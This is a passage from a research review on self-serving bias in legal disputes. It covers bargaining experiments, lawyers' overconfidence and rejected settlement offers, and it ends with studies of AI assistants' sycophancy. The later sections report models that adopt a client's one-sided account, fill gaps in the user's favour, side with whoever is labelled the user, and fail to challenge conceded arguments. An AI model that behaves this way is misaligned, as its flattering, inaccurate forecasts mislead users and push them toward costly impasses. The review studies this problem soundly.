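The series began with *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993). Its 160 participants, half undergraduates and half law students, read a condensed file from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after the driver's car hit him from behind at a dangerous intersection. The driver admitted to drinking earlier that day, but nobody had seen the collision, and the claim for pain and suffering looked high next to the medical evidence. The researchers chose an ambiguous file because they expected more bias where each side had plenty to argue.

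They assigned each student at random to the motorcyclist's side or the driver's. Before bargaining, each student predicted how much a judge had awarded and named a fair settlement. On average, the plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than the defendants did, and their fair settlement was $17,709 higher, according to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. The award itself was $30,560, so the two gaps came to 48% and 58% of it. (Stark and Milyavsky add that the figure came from an expert's valuation of the file rather than a judge's ruling, which the students did not know.)

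The further apart a pair's predictions were, the longer the pair bargained and the more likely it was to reach an impasse. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, later ran the same case with 49 pairs of MBA students. The plaintiff's prediction was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not.

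The design rules out private information, the main rival explanation for failed settlements, because both students had the same file and knew it. Bluffing probably does not explain the predictions either, since students made them before the talks and earned a bonus for accuracy. But the 1993 results alone cannot show that the gap in predictions caused the impasses, because stubbornness could lead a student both to predict a favourable award and to refuse to compromise.

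### Learning one's side before or after reading

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) dealt with this problem by varying when pairs learned their sides. Some pairs learned them before reading the file. Others read the file, predicted the award and named a fair settlement, then learned their sides just before bargaining.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) gave students at MIT bargaining rules that made delay expensive. The defendant started with $10 of real money, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the case. Every five minutes, both students submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint; otherwise, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. After six rounds without a settlement, the judge's award took effect and each side had lost $25,000 in fees.

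Among the pairs who knew their sides while reading, 28% reached an impasse, and the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. Among those who learned their sides afterwards, 6% reached an impasse, and the gap was about $6,900. The students in this second group made their predictions before they had a side, so the $6,900 gap can only be due to chance.

Stubborn students should have been about equally common in both groups. Both groups also had the same file, the same fees and the same reasons to bargain hard once the talks began. The difference in impasses therefore probably came from what happened while the students were reading. Autor also notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in the students' perceptions, as expected if it worked by changing those perceptions.

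The test does not show which perceptions led to impasse. Learning their side early changed students' views of a fair settlement as well as their forecasts of the award, and in the 1993 experiment disagreement about fairness predicted impasse better than disagreement about the award did. Students who had written down a neutral estimate may also have felt bound by it later.

Knowing their side early widened the gap between the students' estimates by nearly $12,000 on a claim of $100,000. This is close to the 12 percentage points of extra confidence that would eliminate the engineer's settlement range in the earlier example. The students had more room to settle than he did at first, because settling in the first round would save the two sides a combined $50,000 in fees. A gap of $18,600 should therefore still have left a wide settlement range. But settling later could not recover fees already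 paid, so the remaining savings fell to $20,000 by the fourth round, $10,000 by the fifth, and nothing by the sixth. In theory, a pair with a gap of $18,600 could settle up to the fourth round, and a pair with a gap of $6,900 could settle up to the fifth.

In real lawsuits, much of the spending comes at trial, so a late settlement still saves a lot of money. The same gap between the parties' estimates might therefore cause fewer impasses in real lawsuits than in the laboratory.

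### Later experiments with the same case

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the timing test in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their sides before reading, but the effect was much smaller than in 1995. When Hippel and Hoeppner used a Bayesian analysis to compare the original finding with no effect, the new data put most of the weight on no effect. They attribute this to the smaller effect they observed under tightly controlled conditions, and consider the replication a success. That seems a little generous. The direction of the effect has held up, but the 22-point difference in impasse rates from 1995 is probably too large to expect elsewhere.

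Stark and Milyavsky gave the file to 468 students at twelve US law schools, who this time acted as the parties' lawyers. They raised all the dollar figures by half to allow for inflation, which made the award $45,840. They also changed the fairness question from what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement to what the students themselves considered fair, whatever the judge might award.

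Half of the students first listed the weaknesses of their own case. In the other half, those representing the plaintiff predicted an award $8,172 higher than those representing the defendant. This gap was 18% of the award, far less than the 48% in 1993, and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Their views of a fair settlement differed by $16,351, or 36% of the award, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Relative to the spread of the students' answers, the gap in predictions was little more than half as large as in 1993, but the gap in views of a fair settlement was almost the same size.

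The students may have predicted the award more neutrally because they were acting as lawyers, although that role did not make them neutral about fairness. Or law school may have taught them to think like judges, but the law students in 1993 were about as biased as the undergraduates. Stark and Milyavsky did not study how the students bargained, so their results do not show whether the remaining disagreement would have prevented settlements.

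The economic theory covers only forecasts, but an assistant can also influence what a user considers fair. An assistant could give the dismissed supervisor a realistic estimate of her chances and still tell her that $25,000 is an insult after eight years of service. She might then refuse an offer she knows is better than a trial. A test that compared only the chances of winning that assistants gave each side would miss the cause. Stark and Milyavsky expect fairness to matter even more in disputes over discrimination or other deliberate misconduct than in a car accident between strangers.

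Stark and Milyavsky also found more bias among students with a high "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. Only the 14% with the highest scores showed a statistically clear bias in their predictions of the award. Average effects may therefore hide a minority of parties whose forecasts are badly distorted. If such people also like an assistant's confident verdicts, the assistant could do most of its harm among them, but the study did not test how the students respond to advice.

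### Selective memory and weighting

Students given the same information reached different forecasts. In the 1993 experiment, each side remembered more of the arguments that favoured it and thought a judge would find its arguments stronger. In the 1995 experiment, students also rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of their own and their coauthors' work, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from this selective evaluation of information.

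The replication supports the original findings. Hippel and Hoeppner estimated that students' one-sided weighting of arguments accounted for the whole effect that learning their sides early had on settlement. This estimate is weaker evidence than the timing test, because they could randomise when students learned their sides but not how students weighed the arguments. Learning their sides early might also have changed something else, such as students' determination to win, that affected both the weighting and the bargaining.

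An assistant that supplies only favourable arguments would act at the same stage. Suppose the engineer has read eight points in his favour and eight in the company's, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the side it favours, as in the earlier example. If he gives all 16 their proper weight, they cancel out and he estimates his chance of winning at 50%. If he forgets two of the company's points, his estimate rises to 69%. If his assistant then supplies two new points for him and none for the company, it rises to 84%.

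An assistant that only repeated the eight points he already had should not change his estimate, though repetition might make the points easier to remember or seem stronger. One that reminded him of the two forgotten points would bring him back to 50%. How much an agreeable assistant inflates his estimate thus depends partly on how selective he has already been, because someone who has talked himself into near certainty cannot become much more confident.

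The students had both sides' arguments in front of them. Babcock and colleagues found that asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case nearly eliminated impasses, which suggests that they could find the points against them once they looked. The engineer's assistant, however, usually has only his account, so he and the assistant may both be unaware of the company's best arguments.

The engineer knew which side he was on from the day he was dismissed, so he resembles the students who learned their side before reading. An assistant can strengthen or weaken his one-sided reading, but it cannot give him the neutral first impression that the other students had. The timing test therefore does not show that an assistant is harmless if he reads the documents first.

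### Coming to believe one's own arguments

Preparing a case can also make people believe in it. Practising lawyers tend to be overconfident, but they choose their clients and fields, so they might take cases they already believe in. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided this problem by surveying students who had not chosen their sides in moot court competitions (mock appeals) at four US law schools. After the competitions, the students overwhelmingly thought the legal merits favoured the side they had argued.

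Those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) shows that a role can bias predictions in much less time. Over six semesters, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, as lawyers for one side or as judges. Most got their roles and a short summary of the case in class, read for up to half an hour and argued for ten minutes. Afterwards, half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and a fifth of those who had represented the defendant.

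Students who had learned their roles five days earlier showed about the same difference. So did students who first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from it. A reminder to "stay objective" at the end of an assistant's encouraging answer may therefore do little good.

Spamann notes that the 30-point difference is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. An experimenter can infer bias from the difference because the two groups had the same information. But nobody knew the true chance that the government would win, so the difference alone does not show how much of the bias came from each group. The role gap in an assistant's answers has the same limitation.

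In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) looked for the effect outside the classroom, among 473 people at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them about relevant facts and how often their side would win in other rooms debating the same motion. The second question measures confidence in the case itself, because it leaves out the debater's own skill.

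By then, debaters were already more likely to believe facts that suited their side, and more confident that it would win elsewhere. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed only weak signs of the same bias. On average, the effects were about 21% as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked unusually divisive topics, or that journals were more likely to publish large effects. Either explanation would be a reason to expect a smaller effect in ordinary disputes than in the first motorcycle experiments.

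The bias was small but hard to remove. An hour of debate did not noticeably reduce it, even though debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterwards. In the online competitions, raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. Experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about the facts but were just as overconfident about their side's chances. If parties to a lawsuit behave similarly, the engineer may read every letter from the company's lawyers and still keep most of his confidence.

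Debaters became biased while preparing, which is also when many people use an assistant. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into arguments for their own side and did not fully allow for this when judging the case. An assistant that drafts the engineer's letter could increase his bias by giving him more one-sided arguments to read. It could also reduce his bias if people are convinced mainly by arguments they work out themselves, because the assistant would now do that work for him. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger, because everyone in them prepared their own case.

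Some evidence suggests that people argue a case better when they believe in it. Judges gave higher scores to debaters who already agreed with their assigned side. Yet Eigen and Listokin found that overconfident moot court students were worse advocates. The debating result is easier to interpret because chance decided who argued a position they already held. In moot court, weaker students may have been worse both at arguing and at seeing the problems with their case. Neither result shows that confidence brings a better settlement, as it can in Bar-Gill's model.

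### Motive or attention

Researchers disagree about why people favour their own side. Some think people want their side to be right, and this desire shapes how they read the evidence. Others think the bias is a by-product of attention. People spend more time on their own side's arguments, remember them better and then mistake what comes to mind for a fair sample. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* applies the second explanation to an auditor who has just argued that a client should keep her firm because she can help the client succeed. When she later reports on whether the client can stay in business, those arguments are still fresh in her mind.

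Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" because an earlier experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner found that the bias lasted after people had given up their roles and no longer had a reason to favour either side. In the same experiment, a €100 reward for accurate predictions did not reduce the bias. Both findings fit the attention account, as does the finding that asking people to list the weaknesses of their case reduces the bias. But they do not rule out motive as a cause, since people could keep a belief that began as wishful thinking even after they no longer had a reason to want it to be true. In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, listing weaknesses removed the bias in students' predictions but left their views of fairness almost unchanged, so the two judgments may have different causes.

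Spamann argues that the cause makes little practical difference, because a lawyer's forecast is wrong either way. The cause matters more when the user consults an assistant. If the problem is attention, an assistant that sets out both sides' arguments should improve the user's forecast, even if the user never asked for the other side. If the problem is motive, the user may dismiss the unwelcome half of the answer, push back or rephrase the question until the assistant agrees. A balanced first answer would then help little unless the assistant also held its position.

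### How far the results apply

An impasse in the 1995 experiment cost each student $2.50 in fees, and none of them had been injured or dismissed. Higher stakes might make people more careful, although the larger rewards in the later experiments did not. Real anger and losses might instead strengthen the bias. Autor adds that students may have guessed what the researchers expected and behaved accordingly. Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence that might be too suggestive from the earlier instruction to list weaknesses, but the rest still alerted the students who received it to the bias.

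The bargaining results also depend heavily on the file from a single motorcycle accident, which was used in the experiments of 1993, 1995 and 1997 and in the replication of the timing test. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) provides some support from a different task. Negotiators who failed to agree faced a simulated strike that cost both sides money, and strikes lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair outcome were more biased. The moot court and debating studies cover other subjects, but their participants did not bargain over a settlement.

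Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also leaves out much of the strategy in real negotiations. A company may refuse to settle with one employee to discourage claims from others, and a lawyer's interests may differ from the client's. The students had half an hour to settle and could not set the case aside, look for new evidence or ask anyone for a second opinion. A party with an AI assistant can keep asking for opinions until they get one they like.

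## Evidence from lawyers, labour negotiations and real cases without AI

For many people in a dispute, the alternative to an AI assistant is a lawyer, and lawyers misjudge cases too. Records from before chatbots show how far off lawyers' forecasts were and how much parties lost by refusing settlement offers. The stakes were much higher than in the motorcycle experiments, but the parties were not randomly assigned to sides, so it is harder to tell why a settlement failed.

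### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked lawyers across the United States to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned the lawyers after the cases ended and obtained results from 481 of them, 70% of whom had chosen civil cases.

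Of these lawyers, 44% fell short of their minimum goal, 32% matched it and 24% exceeded it. On average, they had put their chances of meeting that goal at 64%, about 7 percentage points too high.

Well-calibrated lawyers would reach 70% of the goals they gave a 70% chance. These lawyers were well calibrated only when their confidence was between about 46% and 65%. Those with less confidence gave themselves a 27% chance on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Confidence was still informative, since the most confident lawyers succeeded more often than the least confident. But when a lawyer says "90%", the client's chance is probably closer to 70%.

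More experienced lawyers were no less overconfident. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were 63% confident and succeeded 55% of the time, while those with less experience were 65% confident and succeeded 57% of the time. One reason may be that lawyers learn little from their failures because they remember some of them as successes. In the follow-up interviews, 66% said they had achieved their goal, although only 57% had. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also suggest that experienced lawyers may take on harder cases.

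Before 212 of the lawyers gave their estimates, the researchers asked them to think of reasons why they might fail. Eighteen gave none. Average confidence was 64.3% both in this group and among the other lawyers. Listing weaknesses had nearly eliminated impasses among students bargaining over the motorcycle case, but the lawyers were judging their own cases and had more invested in them.

In civil cases, nearly all the overconfidence was on the plaintiffs' side. Lawyers on both sides were 65% confident of reaching their minimum goals, but plaintiffs' lawyers reached theirs 52% of the time and defendants' lawyers 63%. An error of 13 points would eliminate the settlement range in the engineer's case. But most of the civil cases settled, and one settlement can meet both sides' minimum goals, so these figures do not measure how far apart two opposing lawyers' forecasts of a trial verdict would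 be.

The choice of cases may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. Even lawyers with no general bias may be too optimistic about some cases and too pessimistic about others. The cases they are pessimistic about tend to settle early, so the cases still heading for trial include more of those they are optimistic about. Lawyers asked about these remaining cases would seem overconfident. Many cases also dropped out of the study. It collected forecasts from 859 lawyers, but courts postponed 331 of the trials until after it had ended.

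### Rejected offers and trial results

In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) studied 2,054 Californian civil cases, reported between November 2002 and December 2005, that went to trial or arbitration after settlement negotiations failed. For each side, they compared the result with the other side's last offer. A party made a "decision error" if the result was no better than the offer it had rejected.

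| Who made the error | Share of cases | Plaintiff's average demand | Defendant's average offer | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | 61.2% | $565,800 | $48,700 | $5,700 |
| Defendant | 24.3% | $770,900 | $222,400 | $1,910,900 |
| Neither | 14.5% | $918,600 | $191,300 | $467,800 |

Plaintiffs made errors far more often than defendants, but their errors cost an average of $43,100, compared with $1.14 million for defendants. Much of this difference arises because a plaintiff who refuses $48,700 can lose at most that amount, plus any costs. A defendant who refuses to pay $770,900 has no such limit, because a jury may award several times as much.

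Kiser and colleagues also attribute the difference to framing, following an earlier study by Jeffrey Rachlinski (1996). People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. Most plaintiffs are therefore cautious, because they choose between a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. Defendants gamble more because they choose between a certain loss and a chance of losing nothing. This account is compatible with how often plaintiffs refused offers, because defendants who are willing to gamble make low offers that even a cautious plaintiff may refuse.

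The pattern also holds in employment disputes like the engineer's. In 139 such cases, plaintiffs made errors 51% of the time, at an average cost of $64,800, and defendants 32% of the time, at an average cost of $1.4 million. Employers also refuse offers they should have taken, which the British law firms overlook when they complain about employees refusing reasonable ones.

A reasonable decision can still count as a decision error. Suppose the engineer's 60% estimate is correct, so that a trial is worth $45,000 to him on average, and the company offers $40,000. Refusing is reasonable if he can afford the risk, but it will count as an error the 40% of the time that he loses. If the company instead offered $90,000, refusing would be a serious mistake, yet it would count as an error at the same 40% rate, because the comparison ignores what he spends on his own lawyer.

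On average, the Californian plaintiffs won more at trial than the offers they had refused. Across all the cases, the average award works out at about $536,000 and the average final offer at about $112,000. In medical malpractice cases, plaintiffs made errors 81% of the time, yet the average award was $235,000 and the average offer $31,000. These averages leave out the plaintiffs' legal fees and depend on a small number of very large awards. A law firm with hundreds of cases can wait for one of those awards, but a plaintiff with a single case will probably lose the money on offer. Comparing awards with offers does not show whether a plaintiff was overconfident, because that depends on what the plaintiff forecast when refusing. Such comparisons are therefore also of limited use for measuring the harm from assistants.

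The records also leave out everyone who settled, which affects how to interpret one of the study's more surprising results. Under Section 998 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a party can make a formal offer, and an opponent who refuses it and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of that party's costs. When only the defendant had made such an offer, plaintiffs made errors in 83% of cases, compared with 61% when neither side had. Kiser and colleagues ask whether the threat of a penalty encourages people to gamble. But if the threat persuades most plaintiffs with weak cases to settle, those who remain will mostly be people who have misjudged their chances. The rule could then reduce bad refusals overall while raising the error rate among cases that go to trial.

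Errors were already frequent decades ago. Kiser and colleagues also sampled every fifth year between 1964 and 2004 and found that plaintiffs' error rate ranged from 50% to 68%. That much variation would make a modest effect of AI assistants hard to detect.

### Teachers' pay and baseball salaries

The court records contain offers and results but no forecasts. A study of teachers' pay gives better evidence of what the parties believed. Teachers' unions and school boards often argue about pay by pointing to similar districts, but they have to decide which districts are similar. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, predicted that each side would choose districts that helped its case, and that strikes would be more common where the two sides' choices differed more. They surveyed school board presidents and the heads of teachers' unions, as Scientific American's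 *A fun DIY science goodie* describes, and combined the responses with records of contract negotiations in Pennsylvania. The data supported both predictions.

These people were negotiating over real salaries, and they could all find out what other districts paid, so their disagreement came from the choice of examples rather than from one side having secret information. An assistant could likewise raise the award the engineer expects by comparing him with a few senior managers who won large sums.

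The study provides weaker evidence than the experiments do that bias causes impasse. According to lecture notes from MIT, the negotiators may have named favourable districts for strategic reasons, and some other factor may explain the results. For example, years of hostility between a union and a board could make them choose extreme comparisons and also lead to a strike.

In baseball salary negotiations, too, both sides can see most of the relevant facts, including the player's statistics and what similar players earn. *The Causes of Bargaining Failure* (Farmer, Pecorino and Stango, 2004) used these negotiations to study why bargaining breaks down. Under baseball's arbitration rules, a player and a team who cannot agree on a salary each submit a figure to a panel of three arbitrators, which must choose one of the two (Fink, 2023, *Team Versus Player*). An unrealistic figure is therefore likely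 to lose.

Most of these disputes settle. Notre Dame Magazine reports that 476 of about 2,900 cases between 1973 and 2007, or 16%, reached a hearing. In a typical settlement, the pitcher Chris Capuano asked for $3.7 million, the Milwaukee Brewers offered $2.8 million, and they agreed on the midpoint, $3.25 million. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* attributes the high settlement rate to at least one side's dislike of risk.

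Teams won 273 of the 476 hearings, or 57%. This could mean players are overconfident, but a player may also ask for a high salary knowing that the panel will probably refuse it, because winning would pay more. Teams may also settle the cases they expect to lose.

Laboratory evidence supports the role of optimism more directly. In experiments with the same kind of arbitration, *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* found that optimistic expectations moved the two sides' final positions further apart and made a dispute more likely. The rule is meant to encourage realistic figures, but an optimist expects the panel to agree with a high figure and so sees little danger in submitting it. If a flattering assistant made a player similarly optimistic, the threat of losing at a hearing might do little to correct that optimism.

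### Fees and the comparison with human advisers

A lawyer's advice can also reflect how the client pays. Suppose the engineer's lawyer works for a contingency fee of one third of whatever the engineer recovers, and bears the $15,000 cost of a trial. If the company offers $40,000, a settlement would bring the lawyer about $13,300 and the engineer about $26,700. With a 60% chance of winning $100,000, a trial would bring the lawyer only $5,000 on average after costs, and the engineer $40,000. The lawyer therefore has a reason to recommend the settlement, even though the engineer would do better on average at trial. A lawyer who charged by the hour would have the opposite incentive, because a trial would bring in $15,000 in fees.

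The data do not fit this simple picture well. Kiser and colleagues found that plaintiffs erred more often in some types of case where contingency fees are common, such as medical malpractice (81%), than in contract cases (44%), where they are not. They also cite an unpublished 1998 manuscript by Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and Loftus, in which contingency-fee lawyers were as confident as other lawyers but won 42% of their cases, compared with 56% for all lawyers. Contingency-fee lawyers may take more long shots because one large award can pay for several losses. But the Californian records do not give the fee arrangement in each case, and malpractice cases differ from contract cases in many other ways.

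Training may matter more than experience. In a separate sample of 369 Californian cases, one side's lawyer also worked as a mediator. Plaintiffs with such a lawyer made errors 49% of the time, compared with 61% in the main study. These lawyers may have learned to see a case from both sides, or their cases may have been different. Some of the cases dated from as early as 1985.

An assistant could match a typical lawyer without forecasting perfectly. If it overstated plaintiffs' chances by 5 percentage points on average, it would be more realistic than the plaintiffs' lawyers whom Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues studied. A fair comparison would give assistants and lawyers the same cases and use the advice that clients actually receive, because lawyers have a duty to be candid with clients and may tell them something different from what they tell a researcher. An assistant could also add to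 a lawyer's overconfidence instead of replacing it, if a client who has heard from a chatbot that the chance of winning is 80% looks for a lawyer who agrees.

Without an assistant, a self-represented litigant may have no advice. Neither study of legal cases covers such litigants, since every party in the Californian records had a lawyer and the forecasts in the other study came from lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also did not ask the clients for their own forecasts, so their results do not show whether an overconfident lawyer is still more realistic than a client judging the case alone.

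## Tests of what assistants tell people about their own disputes

Researchers can test an assistant's advice without involving a real client. They can give a model a dispute that a court has already decided and compare its answer with the court's. They can also change only which side is asking and see whether the answer changes. Such tests examine the first step of the suspected harm, in which the assistant favours its user. So far they mostly cover how models handle a client's story and whose side the models take. They rarely cover the chance of winning that a model gives each side, which matters most for settlement.

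### A client with a one-sided account

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on conversations much like the dismissed supervisor's. They started with 461 published court decisions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 from US federal courts. Legal experts wrote the facts of each case twice, once as the client believed them and once as the court found them. Each case has about 12 facts, and the two versions differ on about 69% of them. The experts also checked that a careful interviewer could discover each mistaken belief from undisputed facts.

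One model then plays the client and answers only from the client's version. The model under test plays the lawyer, can ask questions for up to ten turns, and writes a memo analysing the case. A panel of up to three other models grades the conversation and the memo against both versions of the facts. On a sample of 422 grading decisions, legal experts agreed with the panel 95.5% of the time.

The panel gives five scores between 0 and 1. "Facts covered" is the share of the facts that the model identified, whether or not it interpreted them correctly. "Questions asked" is the share of the experts' recommended questions that it put to the client. "Facts right" is the share of the facts that it handled correctly in the memo, which for a disputed fact means correcting or qualifying the client's version. "Issues resolved" is the share of the experts' legal points that the memo addressed. "Claims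 supported" falls when the model invents support not found in the conversation.

| Model | Facts covered | Questions asked | Facts right | Issues resolved | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
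| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The client and the court agree on about 31% of the facts, so a model that wrote down everything the client believed would get about that share right. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, got 58% right. Grok 4.1 Fast covered almost as many facts as GPT-5.5 but got only 44% right, and more of its claims lacked support. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, came last on every score.

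Zhang, Shi and colleagues regard high coverage combined with few corrected facts as a sign of sycophancy. They say the model starts from the client's theory and then uses its legal knowledge to support it. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, but it got only 10% of the facts right and resolved none of the issues. Its memo made no unsupported claims, so checking for inventions would not have revealed the problem. The client thought the employer had underpaid wages, and the model argued this without first establishing whether a contract or policy promised the bonus.

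In another case, about an online report and a photograph, the client gave short and evasive answers. Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps in the client's favour, assuming that the report was fabricated and that people could identify the person in the photograph. It should have recorded both points as unknown.

These examples are convincing, but the scores are an indirect measure of sycophancy. A model may leave a mistaken belief uncorrected because it does not know the law or did not ask the right question. Across the 26 models, those that gathered information better also reasoned better, with a correlation of 0.94, so general ability probably explains much of the difference between them. Having the opposing party consult the same models about the same cases would have shown how much the client's role contributed.

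Models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk, but clients who challenged them got almost as good advice as cooperative clients did. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, however, found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. The simulated clients challenged a model while it was interviewing them, which may be easier to withstand than a user's objection to its conclusion.

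The setting probably makes the models look better than they would in ordinary use, since it gives them ten turns and an explicit option to question the client. The supervisor's assistant might answer her first message without asking anything.

### A practice judge who does not object

A party can also use an assistant to rehearse an argument, which should expose the weak points of the case. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* with 62 cases argued before the US Supreme Court in the first half of 2024. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played individual justices and wrote the next question in an argument. Some versions could search the case files.

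To test for sycophancy, the researchers replaced the lawyer's latest answer with one that a real justice would be expected to challenge. In some tests the lawyer was rude or made political remarks that contradicted the justice's known views. In others the lawyer conceded the case and began arguing for the other side. Even the best simulators objected to fewer than 40% of the rude answers. They objected to fewer than 10% of the political remarks and changes of side, and only the Gemini versions resisted these to any meaningful degree.

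The simulated justices asked more combative questions than the real ones, so measuring the tone of the questions would not have revealed this failure. The best models also caught over 80% of planted errors in seven of ten categories of faulty reasoning. An engineer who tells his assistant to be tough with him may therefore get hostile questions without being told that he has just conceded his case.

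Some of these failures may have causes other than sycophancy. The models had to produce a justice's next question, so they may have focused on the legal issues and ignored everything else. One model, gpt-oss-120b, often lost track of which side the lawyer represented, so it could hardly notice a change of side. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Facts & Fictions*, nevertheless blame training on human preferences. They warn that a lawyer who practises only with an AI coach may be unprepared for real judges. Incomplete coverage adds to that risk, since even the best simulator fully covered only 41% of the legal issues the justices had raised.

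### The same dispute from both sides

No published study seems to have measured the role gap by asking one model for each side's chance of winning the same lawsuit, so its size is unknown. In the closest experiment, the model had to choose a side in everyday disputes.

For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, inheritances and conflicts at work. The model always saw both parties' accounts in full. The researchers changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled "my side". The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

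Each model's preference for a party was measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing that party. GPT-4.1 favoured a party by an average of 9.34 logits more when that party was the user. That shift would raise the probability of siding with someone from 1% to 99%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had an average shift of 16.10 logits. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

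The label almost certainly caused the difference, because the rest of the text was the same. But the figures are weak evidence of how much the label would change a forecast. A model that must answer in one word may choose "You" almost every time even if it favors that answer only slightly, and the same model might change its estimate of the chance of winning by only a few points. Both models are also old now.

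Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) found much smaller differences in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, where they had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 Swiss court rulings for lawyers on opposite sides. They counted how many of the facts for and against one party each summary included. In private-law cases, the balance of these facts was only about 2 percentage points more favourable to the plaintiff in summaries for the plaintiff's lawyer than in those for the opponent's lawyer. In criminal cases, the defence and prosecution summaries differed by 1 to 2 points on the facts and about 7 points on the court's reasoning.

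Swiss-trained readers saw a larger difference in a sample of ten cases. They considered all of o1's defence summaries in the criminal cases favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The models may therefore have slanted the summaries more through emphasis and wording than through the choice of facts. But for most of the lawyers' summaries, the models were told to give arguments that supported the client, so they were partly following instructions. The rulings they summarised also included the outcome, which nobody knows while a dispute is still open.

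*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that when models judged someone to be in the wrong in a separate evaluation, they often left this out of their reply to that person. An assistant might similarly give a realistic forecast to a neutral enquirer and a vaguer, more encouraging one to the engineer. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) found, in a small set of workplace stories, that models often supported the user when the account was in the first person and gave more detached answers when it was in the third person.

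Not every change of perspective helps the user, however. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Retelling the same events from a different narrative point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, while trivial edits changed 7.5%. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often made the models blame the writer more. The paper also cites an earlier finding that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of such conflicts when given each side's framing separately.

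Much of this instability has causes other than taking sides. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the question unchanged, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had a larger effect than changing the point of view. A researcher who asks for each side's chances only once could easily mistake this noise for a role gap.

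Models may also behave differently when agreeing with the user harms someone else, as it does in a lawsuit. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) tests this with a bet that one person can win only if another loses. All four models favoured the user when doing so harmed nobody. When it harmed the other person, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large overcorrected and favoured that person instead. Results from ordinary conversations may therefore overstate how sycophantic some models are in disputes.

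### One-sided information without flattery

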